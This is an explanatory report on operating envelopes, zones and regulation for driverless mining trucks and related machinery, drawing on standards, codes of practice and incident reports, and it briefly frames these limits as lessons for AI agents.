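# Operating envelopes for automated heavy machinery, and what they offer AI safety

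## Automated heavy machines and the sites they work on

Automated heavy machinery is industrial equipment that does some or all of its work with nobody at the controls. In mining it includes haul trucks, loaders, dozers, graders, water carts, excavators and the rigs that drill holes for explosives. Some of the trucks carry 290 tonnes or more, and an error in how one operates can kill someone. So the mine operator, the company that runs the site and is responsible for its safety, sets written limits on where a machine may go, how fast, in what conditions and on which tasks, and specifies how it must respond when it reaches a limit. Together these rules form the machine's operating envelope.

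Developers of AI agents, which act through software tools with little human input between steps, have a related problem because some of those actions are also hard or impossible to undo. Mining companies have spent nearly two decades writing operating limits for automated machines in commercial use and finding out where those limits fail.

### A haul cycle

In an open-pit mine, a truck collects rock from an excavator, tips it at a crusher or a waste dump, and returns for another load. When the truck is driverless, a controller in a control room assigns work to the automated machines and supervises them. The controller's main tool is the supervisor system. *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of ISO's international safety standard for these machines, defines this system as the primary user interface and "command and control centre" for driverless operation. The supervisor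 system pairs the truck with an excavator and a dump. A task planner and a navigation system turn the assignment into a route, and a wireless network links the truck to the control room.

Before the truck can set off, its onboard control needs the truck's position and heading. A satellite receiver and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, usually supply these. The onboard control compares the position and heading with a digital terrain map of the site and sends electronic commands to the steering and brakes.

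The truck follows a mapped road, so safety depends partly on the map being up to date. If a crew moves a road in the morning and nobody updates the map, the truck will take the old road in the afternoon. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists risks that include out-of-date survey plans and intersections that exist in the software but not on the ground. PACE Today, a trade magazine, described a collision of roughly this kind. A driverless truck travelling at about 40 km/h detected a manned water cart in its assigned path too late to avoid it, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system had been inadequate.

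At the loading point, the truck pulls in beside the excavator, which at many mines still has a person in its cab. As the truck hauls its load, it detects obstacles with sensors, typically radar and laser scanners, which make up what ISO terms the perception system. ISO lists four ways this system can fail: it can miss an object or detect it late, detect an object that does not exist, put a real object in the wrong place, or misclassify it. Missing an object can kill someone, whereas detecting a phantom object makes the truck brake unnecessarily and lose production time. Tuning the sensors to ignore phantoms tends to produce more misses.

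The truck dumps its load at an edge, which it often approaches in reverse. An earth bank, or windrow, guards the edge. A waste dump grows as trucks tip onto it, so the map has to show where the edge is today. A truck that leaves its programmed path here can fall to the level below. Once the tray is empty, the supervisor system issues the next assignment, and the cycle repeats until the truck needs fuel or repair. People then have to approach it on foot. To show them which mode a machine is in, ISO recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous and a flashing green one for manual. It also requires that every machine be able to brake to a halt using its onboard systems, and that a person be able to stop it from a safe distance.

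### Degrees of automation

An empty cab does not make a machine autonomous, and the differences matter because they decide which rules apply.

- **Automatic** describes a process, or part of one, in which a machine follows well-defined rules. Antilock brakes are an example. The driver cedes one narrow function to them and stays responsible for everything else.
- **Remote-controlled** machines have a driver who is somewhere else, either within sight of the machine or further off, working over a communications link (tele-remote operation).
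- **Semi-autonomous** machines do part of their work without a person's input. An underground loader may drive itself along a tunnel, for instance, and then wait for a person to fill the bucket by remote control.
- **Autonomous** machines go through their whole normal operating cycle that way.

ISO's formal definition of autonomy applies to a mode of operation, since one machine can switch between modes within a shift. In autonomous mode, a machine performs all its safety-critical and working functions without operator interaction, though a person may still supply the destination. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning of autonomy. The Department of Mines and Petroleum limits autonomy to "a set of defined operations", and neither definition involves the machine choosing its own goals.

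The Western Australian code uses "autonomous" for semi-autonomous machines too. Neither the code nor the ISO standard covers ordinary remote control unless it is part of a system that can also take autonomous control.

### How many there are

The best-documented count comes from a manufacturer, Komatsu (2026), which announced on 22 April 2026 that it had commissioned its 1,000th autonomous "ultra-class" truck, the industry's term for the largest haul trucks. The truck has a payload of 290 tonnes and works at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States. According to company figures reported in Canadian Mining Journal, more than 500 of Komatsu's driverless trucks are from the 930E model line, and customers have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes of material with the system since it came to market in 2008. The sites are in North and South America, Australia and Europe.

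These numbers come from the vendor and count every truck commissioned, including any no longer in use. They leave out smaller trucks and all trucks from other builders, including the Chinese companies EACON and CiDi, which claim fleets of their own. Still, with a thousand of the largest trucks commissioned from one supplier, the technology is well past the pilot stage.

Automation has spread unevenly. In 2015 the Department of Mines and Petroleum judged its benefits to be most obvious in bulk mining, where the work is continuous and large in scale, and expected it to be harder in geologically complex orebodies. Haul trucks suit automation because their work is also continuous, repeating one loop all day. Automation is spreading to other machines. Komatsu now offers autonomous water trucks, and the New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) covers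 eight kinds of machine, from graders to underground loaders.

### Hazard, risk and the hierarchy of control

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. An unguarded dump edge is a hazard even when no truck is near it, but the risk depends on the traffic. Western Australian regulations class mine roads and other areas where mobile machines operate as a principal mining hazard, meaning one with a reasonable potential to kill several people. Such hazards get their own management plans because the consequences are serious enough to warrant one even when the likelihood is low, according to the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026).

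Safety law then ranks the possible responses in a hierarchy of control, and expects a company to start at the top.

| Level | Example from a mine |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop hauling during a storm |
| Substitution | Use a hydraulic fluid that does not catch fire easily |
| Engineering | Build a separate road for light vehicles; pile a windrow along an edge |
| Administrative | Post speed limits; require radio contact before anyone approaches a machine |
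| Personal protective equipment | Issue high-visibility clothing |

The lower levels are weaker because they work only if people comply every time. For example, when a speed limit seems too low for the road, drivers start to ignore it, and then ignore other limits too. The 2026 road code therefore advises mines to redesign a badly shaped stretch of road rather than post a lower limit. For the same reason, it prefers a windrow to a row of cones for closing off dangerous areas.

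Driverless haulage eliminates the hazards to the driver, but for everyone else on the site it is closer to exchanging one set of hazards for another. The NSW Resources Regulator gives a history of such exchanges. Remote control took people away from underground machines that falling rock could bury, but some operators then stood too close to the machines they were steering and were crushed. Tele-remote operation moved the driver out of the mine, but maintenance workers still had to walk up to faulty machines. The driver could also no longer see, hear, feel or smell the machine directly, so a developing fault could go unnoticed until it became serious.

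Even on an automated site, people enter the autonomous operating zone, the designated area where machines may run in autonomous mode, to inspect it, repair machines and maintain roads. If someone unexpectedly encounters a working machine, the regulator treats one death as the maximum reasonable consequence, or several deaths if a group is involved.

The NSW regulator accepts no increase in risk to workers, whatever the business reason for automating. Under the Western Australian code, an automated operation should be at least as safe as a comparable manned one, even when the system has lost communications. That last condition is demanding because a human driver whose radio fails can still see the road.

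### Who sets the rules

The technical reference is ISO 17757. ISO published the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, in 2019, then reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. It covers the machines and the systems and infrastructure around them, including software. ISO standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law or contract refers to them, or when a court treats them as a measure of good practice.

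A code of practice carries more legal weight. Western Australia issued its code for autonomous mining in 2015, after 18 months' work by a group of mine operators, equipment makers and officials. Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* reported the release. Departing from the code is not in itself illegal, and a mine may use another method if it is at least as safe. But a court may treat the code as evidence of what the industry knew about a hazard and its controls, and may rely on it in deciding what was "reasonably practicable", the legal test for how much a company had to do. An inspector may also cite the code when ordering a mine to fix something or stop work. A mine that doesn't follow the code therefore needs a good alternative and records to prove its safety.

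The code is still in force, as far as the regulator's listings show. A revision was reportedly under way in 2023, but the regulator's page for the code, WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still gives the original aims. The Work Health and Safety Act 2020 has replaced the Act under which the state issued the code, but WorkSafe WA's *Work health and safety and transitional codes of practice* confirms that codes approved under the older Act carry over as if the minister had approved them under the new one. The road code of August 2026 is a separate document about traffic at mines generally.

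The principal code for driverless mining in Western Australia is eleven years old. It predates both editions of ISO 17757, which it lists as "under development". It also excludes remote operations centres, so a controller who supervises trucks from a distant city may work in a room the code does not cover.

New South Wales relies on the 2020 guideline, which is advisory. The legislation behind it is binding, and includes a general duty to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable and specific regulations on managing risk. As those regulations stood in 2020, a mine operator had to notify the regulator of any loss of control of a heavy earthmoving machine running remotely or autonomously, any unintended movement or failure to stop, and any collision involving a vehicle. Western Australia's code has a similar list of reportable incidents, which includes a truck failing to stop on command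 but not a truck failing to start.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, cannot compel anyone to follow its guidance, but it has influence through documents that other organisations publish. ISO drew on it for mining expertise in the 2017 edition, and the NSW regulator recommends its guideline on implementing autonomous systems as further reading.

### System builder and mine operator

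All of these rules have to work even though no single company controls the whole system. The system builder designs, supplies or installs it, and the mine operator runs it on a particular site. The Western Australian code lists the responsibilities of each.

The builder sets the performance specifications and the standards that the machine will meet, tests the system and its components, and makes recommendations on cyber security. It must also explain how to maintain and calibrate the system, how quickly the system responds, and which risks the design could not remove. The information on these residual risks matters most to the mine, because site procedures and training have to address them.

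The mine operator assesses whether the site suits automation, writes the working procedures, trains everyone on site, including people who don't work with the trucks, and investigates incidents. It keeps the system within the builder's specifications and asks for advice if anyone modifies it. The operator also supplies and audits parts such as servers, radios and Wi-Fi, so a truck's safety can depend on a network that the truck's manufacturer neither built nor maintains.

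The supplier and the mine operator each need information that only the other has. For an all-stop system, which lets a controller halt every machine under their control, ISO says the supplier's documentation should give the expected and maximum delays between the command and the moment the brakes engage. Without these figures, the operator cannot work out how far a truck will travel after someone calls a stop. The supplier, in turn, cannot know how steep or wet the road will be.

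The Department of Mines and Petroleum acknowledged that the division of duties may differ from site to site and asked the parties to define and agree on it. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety notes that, in law, one person can hold several duties and several people can hold the same one, so a mine operator must still meet its own duty even if the manufacturer shares it. A mine that designs a machine in-house takes on the legal responsibilities of designer and manufacturer. A mine that modifies a machine it bought takes on the same responsibilities for the modification and for any effect it has on the rest of the machine.

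## What an operating envelope is

"Operating envelope" is an umbrella term for a machine's written limits and the responses they require. Mining regulators mostly don't use the term. In its 2015 code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum referred instead to "approved operating parameters", a system's "limitations" and the "autonomous area" in which machines run. One truck's whole envelope is probably spread across the builder's specification, the site's traffic plan, the control software's settings and the project management plan that the company files with the regulator.

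The term has a more settled usage in shipping. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) adapted the operational design domain, a concept from road vehicles, to ships on which automation shares the work with people on board or ashore. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) argued in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* that the road-vehicle concept leaves out human responsibilities. They also wanted an envelope general enough that a ship could move to new waters without a costly re-approval. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* widens the term further to include the system's configurations and its changes of state. Mining needs the wide sense too, because the safety of a driverless truck depends partly on what controllers and road crews do.

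### Design domain, performance, task and permission

The operational design domain (ODD) is the concept closest to an operating envelope, and the easiest to mistake for the whole envelope. The term comes from SAE J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes its definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function", such as weather, geography, time of day and traffic. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a taxonomy for describing those conditions. Shakeri objects to calling it an ODD taxonomy, arguing that rain and road types exist regardless of the vehicle, whereas an ODD is specific to one design and changes when an engineer swaps a sensor.

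On a mine site, the operational design domain (ODD) is the builder's claim about the conditions the truck can handle. The operating envelope also includes the site's decision about what the truck may do. For example, a mine might keep a truck built for night work off a particular road after dark. The envelope also specifies a response for each limit, which a list of design conditions does not.

A machine's operating limits are also separate from its physical limits. On the night of 15 August 2018, a driver in Western Australia died when he lost control of a fully loaded Komatsu 830E on a long ramp. The 830E controls its descent with electric braking, which, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*, cannot slow a loaded truck on a 10% slope once the speed is above 25 km/h. The mine's operating limits were lower, at 20 km/h on the ramp and 16 km/h on the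 approach to the crest, which gave the driver time to engage the electric braking while it could still work. That night the truck's recorded speed on the ramp reached 79 km/h, and the driver never applied the service brake. A driverless truck with the same brakes would need the same margin.

A task is the machine's current job, assigned by the controller or the supervisor system, such as taking a load to the crusher. Tasks change many times in a shift, but the envelope stays the same, and an urgent task does not widen it. If the only road to the crusher is outside the envelope, the load has to wait.

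Permission to start must also be kept separate from the envelope, because confusing the two can hurt someone. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two driverless trucks that stopped, as their protocol required, when a failed communications trailer cut their network coverage. Two operators went to recover the trucks manually, and as they were trying to board, both trucks drove forward. A truck can be within every limit on road, speed and network while a person is climbing its ladder, so permission to move has to come separately, from someone who has checked that the machine is clear. The Department of Mines and Petroleum treats a start without an "all clear" as a reportable incident in its own right.

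### The envelope as a set of combinations

Shakeri gives the ODD a formal definition that extends easily to the envelope. He turns each relevant condition into a variable with a set of possible values: road type can be motorway, regional or rural, speed can be any real number, and so on. If D₁, D₂ and the rest are those sets of values, then every conceivable situation is one point in their product,

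OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

which he calls the operational domain. A specification is a list of statements, each of which compares one variable with a fixed value. The ODD is the set of all points for which the whole specification is true. His example allows a car to drive itself on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. (Even here the translation slips a little, because his formula requires a speed strictly below 60.) The car's present situation is a single point, and monitoring means measuring that point and checking whether the specification holds there.

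For a haul truck, *x* is the current combination of grade, surface, load, visibility, speed and other variables, and *E* is the set of allowed combinations. The truck is within its envelope when *x* belongs to *E*. The envelope also needs a rule that assigns an action to each point near or beyond the edge of *E*. Without this rule, the software can detect that the truck has left *E* but has no specified response.

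Any such specification leaves some variables out. Shakeri's simplest way of handling a gap is the permissive assumption, under which the system may do anything the specification does not mention. If the specification contains nothing about road type, for example, the system may use every type of road. He notes that stricter readings are possible, and people on mine sites work under one of them. The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects a supervisor who meets circumstances that the site rules do not cover to refer them to management for instructions. In the same circumstances, software that checks only the listed statements will carry on. The choice of default matters at least as much for AI agents, whose developers cannot list every condition in advance.

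A specification can include a variable that the truck has no way to measure. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle with no smoke detector. That vehicle could not apply a limit on smoke, however clearly the specification stated it.

### Why separate limits are not enough

Suppose a site sets separate limits of 10% on grade, a full tray on payload and 40 km/h on speed. A loaded truck may be safe at 40 km/h on flat ground, and an empty one may be safe driving slowly down a 10% ramp. A loaded truck going down that ramp at 40 km/h is also within all three limits, but if it is an 830E, its electric braking can no longer slow it.

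Three separate ranges for speed, grade and load describe a box, but the safe region is a box with a corner missing. The site can shrink the box until it fits inside the safe region, in this case by limiting speed to 20 km/h everywhere. That doubles the time for 3 km of flat road from four and a half minutes to nine on every trip. Or it can cut off the corner with a joint rule that forbids a loaded truck from exceeding 20 km/h on a grade above 8%. Shakeri leaves conditional statements like this to future work, although his grammar has "not" and "and", which are enough to forbid a combination. The grammar cannot make the permitted speed fall smoothly as the grade rises, because each statement compares a variable with a fixed number, so a site would have to approximate the curve in steps.

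Resources Safety and Health Queensland's *Excessive watering of haul-roads* (2010) reports that a clay surface can lose up to half its coefficient of friction when it gets wet. A truck can therefore meet a grade limit chosen on a dry road and a wetness limit chosen on a flat one, but still have too little grip to stop on a wet ramp. The envelope has to exclude that combination too.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, separate an ODD into the ranges of its variables and the relations among those variables. They find that the ranges are often fairly evident, but that the relations are "almost impossible to define beforehand", for instance where they depend on weather. A written envelope is also likely to be weakest on the relations, because it is much easier to write one range per line.

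### An envelope for a haul truck

The table gives a partial envelope for one truck. The Western Australian code names the kinds of limit but leaves the figures to builders and sites, so most of the numbers here are invented for illustration. Only the ramp speed limits of 16, 20 and 25 km/h are real, and they come from the mine where the 830E crashed.

| Variable | Limit | How it is monitored | Response at the limit |
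|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 10% at most | Survey before the road enters the map | Supervisor system assigns no route over that stretch until a crew regrades it |
| Road surface | Dry or damp for normal speeds; no haulage on a slick ramp | Rain gauges, road inspections, wheel-slip signals from trucks | Controller applies wet-road speeds, then closes the ramp |
| Visibility | Sensors detect a test object at 80 m | Sensor self-checks and test objects beside the road | Truck slows to match its sensor range; below 30 m the controller suspends haulage |
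| Positioning accuracy | Estimated error of 0.5 m at most | Satellite receiver's error estimate, checked against the inertial unit | Truck slows at 0.3 m and stops at 0.5 m |
| Network delay | Last valid message no more than 1 second old | Timer on board the truck | Truck brakes to a halt and waits for clearance |
| Speed | Loaded, on grades of 8–10%: 20 km/h, and 16 km/h approaching the crest. Elsewhere: 40 km/h dry, 25 km/h wet | Wheel sensors and satellite positioning | Electric braking holds the speed; above 25 km/h on the ramp, service brakes stop the truck |

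Speed is the only one of the six that the truck controls directly. The other rows describe the road, the air or the equipment, and the truck can do little about them except slow down or stop. The responses therefore rely heavily on braking, which is not always safe.

The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2024) shows how this goes wrong. Seven of the fourteen incidents that mines reported for the week of 26 February involved driverless haul trucks out of control. In three of them, an empty truck braked because of a fault signal and then slid. One skidded about 200 feet after snow set off a laser detection fault. Another lost communication and skidded down a ramp. The third had a laser fault and slid roughly 185 metres, ending up in the opposite lane. The trucks braked as they would for a real obstacle or a dead network, but the roads were too slippery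 for that kind of braking.

Weather can push several variables towards their limits at once. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (Teng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists blizzards, sandstorms and heavy rain among the conditions that degrade automated systems in open pits, and names false detections as one danger. Snow can make a sensor report an object that isn't there and also make the road slippery. The last column of the table therefore has the same weakness as separate limits, because each entry responds to one variable when the right action depends on all of them. On ice, the response to a late message might be to slow gently to a crawl, but that means moving for longer without a link to the control room. The truck's braking distance needs its own calculation, and depends on the grade and surface as much as on speed.

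### Where the limits come from

Most limits begin with the system builder's performance specifications. Under the Western Australian code, mine designers should match road surfaces and gradients to them. Because the specifications cannot describe a particular ramp, the site adds a risk assessment. After the 2018 death, WorkSafe WA (2025) recommended assessing each ramp to find the truck's safe operating parameters in line with the manufacturer's standards. It also suggested a chicane or an intersection before the crest to force drivers to slow down.

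Trials then test the figures. The code recommends commissioning in a segregated area, with documented safety tests that the mine can trace to a particular version of the system. It advises companies to start small and simple and build up capacity gradually. It also lists a design speed that ignores operating tolerances as a risk to look for. A truck might take a bend safely at 40 km/h in a test and still need a lower limit once its tyres wear or its speed reading drifts.

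All of this relies on experts to think of the right variables and the right combinations. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, try to recover the allowed set from records of past operation instead. Each distinct record becomes an anchor point in the space of conditions. Around each anchor their method places a smooth bump, αᵢ(*x*), with the value 1 at the anchor and values falling towards 0 further away. The bumps are wide where records lie close together and narrow around an isolated record, so that one odd observation does not open up a large region. The overall score of a condition *x* combines them:

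α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two nearby records each contribute 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. A condition counts as inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers decide what share of valid conditions they can accept wrongly excluding, then use held-back records to set the threshold. If they know a condition lies outside, the procedure repeatedly narrows whichever bump contributes most to its score until the score falls below a chosen ceiling.

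They tested the method on early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they already knew, with 622,110 anchor points for its vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal. More than 99% of the test conditions the method admitted belonged in the ODD. But at a threshold meant to exclude one valid record in ten, it recognised only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the real domain.

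In another test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data to see whether a method would wrongly fill the hole, as in the missing-corner problem. Here the new method did much better than a convex hull, a simple geometric boundary shaped like an elastic sheet stretched around the data points. The hull admitted 54.7% of test points from the hole, and the new method admitted 4.2%. When the researchers supplied points from the hole as known exclusions, that figure fell to 0.55%.

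A mine could tolerate an envelope that misses some valid conditions, since a truck that slows down on a good road loses only time. The more serious problem, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If a fleet took wet ramps at full speed for a year without crashing, the method would include wet ramps at full speed in the envelope. They also have not evaluated the method when conditions shift between development and use, which happens in a pit every time a crew moves a road. They offer the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, alongside expert judgement, and that seems the right use for it.

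### Sudden rain at Jimblebar

Jimblebar, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, became BHP's first fully autonomous iron ore haulage site in November 2017, according to Australian Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara*. On 16 March 2019, as a fast-moving weather system crossed the mine, an unloaded driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h when they collided, and nobody was hurt.

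That account comes from the state regulator's statement, printed in Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. BHP had a procedure for restricting speed but had not applied it to the driverless fleet, "due to the sudden nature of the weather event". The regulator issued an Improvement Notice requiring adequate controls until the mine had finished its investigation. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that both trucks lost traction and that they collided at about 11 pm. No official investigation report seems to be public, so it is hard to tell which version is right.

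Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributed the collision to road conditions rather than a fault in the control system. The software may well have had no fault, but an operating envelope should cover road conditions. If staff had to apply the restriction for wet roads, as the statement suggests, then the trucks' limits changed only when the control room changed them, and a truck on a wet road could still be operating under dry-road limits.

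A limit of this kind bounds the machine only once someone applies it, so its value depends on how quickly they do that compared with how quickly the hazard develops. There is plenty of time to inspect a road surface that wears out over a week, but not one hit by a storm late at night. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Overwatering of roads leads to vehicle incidents* warns that people may miss wet surfaces in the dark, and that they often discover an over-watered road only after something has skidded on it.

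A driver in the cab would not have guaranteed a better result. Safe to Work's *Situational awareness in changing conditions* reports that a manned, empty haul truck in New South Wales slid 50 metres down a ramp at low speed, about half an hour after rain began. But a driver who feels a wheel slip can slow the truck at once, whereas the people supervising the trucks at Jimblebar were in control rooms on site and in Perth. The regulator stressed that these supervisors had to verify local conditions.

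A speed restriction might not have prevented the collision either. The published speeds are those at impact, and 14 km/h is already slow. On a slick enough ramp, no speed is safe and haulage has to stop. The Western Australian code suggests ceasing operations "during adverse weather", but Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* observed that it gives no further guidance on heavy rain. The code doesn't specify a rainfall figure or friction reading at which to stop.

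Rain gauges and wheel-slip signals could supply such a trigger, so that a busy controller would not have to make the first decision. Earthmovers Magazine reported that the New South Wales regulator recommended engineering controls, such as speed limiters and alarms, after other traction incidents. The drawback of a slip signal is that one truck must slip before the others slow down.

A stricter design would treat roads as wet by default. Trucks would run at wet-road speeds, or stay off the steepest ramps, unless a gauge or an inspection had confirmed a dry surface within, say, the past fifteen minutes. Once that confirmation expired, the wet-road restrictions would apply again, whether or not anyone had noticed rain. But trucks would haul slowly on dry roads every time a gauge failed or an inspection ran late, and mine managers under pressure to produce would soon want a longer interval.

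## Where automated machines and people may go

Wet-road speed limits and visibility limits control how a truck moves, but an operating envelope must also set where the truck may go and who else may be there. Mines do this with an autonomous operating zone (AOZ), the area set aside for machines in autonomous mode.

Because people enter the zone too, the mine also needs what ISO calls an access control system. This may be a physical barrier or an electronic system that monitors, authorises and controls the movement of people and equipment between the zone and other areas.

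Most autonomous mining requires a designated area. GMG's *Autonomous system in mining* uses a scale from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5. Machines at levels 3 and 4 work autonomously only in a designated area. A level 5 machine could work with or without one.

### Setting up a zone

Planners first decide which facilities go inside the automated machines' zone. The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks them to consider where to put fuel bays, crushers, workshops and meal rooms, because each location affects how often people and machines meet. For example, mechanics and delivery drivers enter the zone every day if the workshop is inside it, whereas the trucks come out to the mechanics if the workshop is outside.

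A smaller zone can also limit the harm from an error, since a driverless sprayer that stays in one paddock cannot hit a car on the road. Grain Producers Australia's *Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021), a code of practice based partly on the mining code, lists a limited area of operation among the controls that reduce the consequences of an error.

Surveyors measure the ground, and planners use the survey to check the mine design. The software stores the boundary of the permitted area as a geofence, a polygon of map coordinates, and tests whether each machine's position lies inside it. A truck at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in a second. If the software checked only the current position, once a second, the truck could be up to 11 metres past the boundary before the software sent a stop command. The software therefore has to predict where the truck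 is going and brake early, by a margin that depends on the truck's stopping distance. These checks also depend on a current survey, because an old one can put the polygon in the wrong place.

On the ground, crews mark the same line with windrows and signs, and leave as few openings as they can. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends choosing the type of closure by how long it will last and what hazards lie behind it. An entry point may have an automatic barrier or a staffed checkpoint, and a procedure for getting permission. On the radio, drivers should use call signs or vehicle numbers instead of personal names, and acknowledge each message before acting on it.

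Manned vehicles that regularly enter the zone usually carry a tracking unit, which reports their position to the control system and often shows the driver where the automated machines are. Visitors follow an escort. The department gives the example of a maintenance van, which often has to attend breakdowns in working areas and should be escorted and closely supervised. If only the escort vehicle has a tracking unit, the visitor has to stay close to it, because the control system cannot otherwise locate the visitor.

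Ambulance and fire crews need the same help at short notice. The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises that a member of the autonomous mining team brief the emergency crew and, if necessary, escort them to the scene. The mine also needs a procedure for isolating all or part of the zone.

### Keeping machines in and people out

Keeping automated machines inside a boundary works differently from keeping people out. A driverless truck has a receiver and electronic brakes, so software can stop it at the edge of its zone. The software usually cannot control the brakes of a manned vehicle, so when such a vehicle crosses the boundary, the system can sound an alarm or stop the automated machines inside.

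The NSW Resources Regulator distinguishes two kinds of detection equipment on vehicles. Collision avoidance technology, such as a reversing radar that applies the brakes, detects a vehicle or person and acts automatically. Proximity detection technology, such as a reversing camera with a distance alarm, only gives a warning, so someone must notice it and have time to react.

| Boundary | What happens at a crossing | Main weakness |
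|---|---|---|
| Sign or row of cones | Nothing | People can miss it or ignore it |
| Windrow | The bank blocks or slows a vehicle | People can climb over it, and machines can wear it away |
| Geofence for automated machines | The system stops the machine | It does nothing about people coming in |
| Geofence for tracked manned vehicles | An alarm sounds | It cannot detect a vehicle without a working unit |
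| Light curtain or laser gate linked to the stop system | The automated machines stop | It cannot detect someone who is already inside |

Responsibility for these boundaries is also split. ISO's (2024) standard for autonomous farm machinery covers the systems that prevent a machine from leaving its zone, but not the zone itself. A tractor's manufacturer can make it stop at the edge of a field, but the farmer has to decide where that edge is and whether to put up a fence.

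### Switching an area between manual and autonomous work

Mines often switch part of an autonomous zone to manual work, for example to rebuild a road, and switch it back afterwards. The Department of Mines and Petroleum treats the switch as a risk in itself, because the crew may have altered the area without anyone recording it. It recommends a procedure for checking, clearing and acknowledging each switch, but leaves the details to the site.

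A cautious return to autonomous work might start with a survey of whatever the crew moved and an inspection of the windrows. The manned vehicles would then leave, and one person would drive through the area to confirm that it was empty and report to the controller. The controller would repeat the report back before changing the area's status. To let people back in, the controller would halt the machines first and open the entry point last.

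The drive through the area matters because a light curtain detects only crossings. If a surveyor walked in while the area was manual and is still there, nothing will trigger a stop when the trucks start again.

### Full exclusion underground

Automated underground loaders usually work in an area that people may not enter. A tunnel has few openings, so the mine can put a barrier across each one and have the machines stop whenever someone crosses it.

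*Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments* (Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punekkat) proposes a system for a tunnel that automated and manned machines must share. The single-lane tunnel is 5 km long and 6 m wide. The machines are up to 3 m wide, so two of the widest side by side would leave no space. The system therefore divides the tunnel into zones, each with a meeting area where one machine can wait for another to pass. Laser gates and parking sensors detect which areas are occupied.

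An automatic safety controller records whether each zone and machine is in autonomous mode. The person managing traffic can request a change, but it takes effect only if the safety controller grants it. If a manned machine enters an autonomous zone, or a manual zone where another machine is still running autonomously, the safety controller stops every automated machine in the tunnel and signals the drivers to stop. People then restart the machines by hand.

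Stopping the whole tunnel loses a lot of production. If ten machines are working and it takes 15 minutes to remove a stray vehicle, the mine loses two and a half machine-hours, even though some of those machines may have been kilometres away. Dividing the tunnel into zones improves the flow of traffic but does not reduce this loss, because the stop applies to every zone. Stopping only the nearby zones would lose less production, but the system would have to track where the vehicle had gone.

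An automated zone can also exclude machines that use another manufacturer's control system. Global Mining Review's *Sandvik introduces Access Control System for autonomous underground mining* describes a product that, according to Sandvik, lets machines from different manufacturers use the same zone at different times.

Exclusion assumes that people enter only through the barriers, but it does not require them to know where the machines are. The tunnel design also assumes that drivers never leave their vehicles and that anyone on foot stays in a guarded area. Production pressure can undermine these assumptions. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues warn that expectations of higher productivity may lead to site designs in which workers spend too much time inside autonomous zones.

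### Mixed traffic on the surface

Keeping people entirely away from automated trucks would be hard in an open pit. Excavators often have drivers, and graders and water carts use the same roads as the trucks. If the whole fleet stopped each time one of these machines entered, little time would be left for haulage.

Surface mines usually let manned vehicles into the zone while the automated trucks are running. The control system receives each vehicle's position from its tracking unit and routes or slows the trucks around it. The trucks' own sensors provide a second layer of protection. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests that mines consider separate roads for light vehicles. This would reduce encounters with the trucks, but mines would have more roads to build and maintain.

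Mixed traffic avoids the long stoppages that exclusion causes, but the mine has to equip the manned vehicles, train their drivers and accept a short delay whenever a truck gives way. The mine also relies much more on drivers to follow the traffic rules and stay in their vehicles unless cleared to get out, and on someone to make sure the tracking units work. A driver with a faulty unit may be in more danger than one who knows they have no unit, because the first driver expects the trucks to keep away.

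### Graded zones in warehouses and factories

Warehouses fall between these two models. Under ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, a site divides its floor into zones with different levels of protection. In an ordinary operating zone, people can walk in the same aisles as the trucks. The trucks must detect and stop for anyone in their path, and the site must leave about half a metre clear on each side so that nobody is trapped against a wall.

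The site marks an operating hazard zone where there is less space or the sensors cannot fully protect people, and adds precautions there such as lower speeds and extra warnings. Only authorised people may enter a restricted zone. A confined zone has a fence and interlocked gates, so opening a gate stops the trucks inside.

Industrial robots also vary in how close people may come. A robot in a fenced cell can run at full speed, and opening the gate stops it. In a shared cell, the robot may slow down as a person approaches and stop if they come too close. Some shared robots can touch a person, because the system limits their force enough to prevent injury. Mines cannot allow such contact with haul trucks, which can crush someone even at walking pace.

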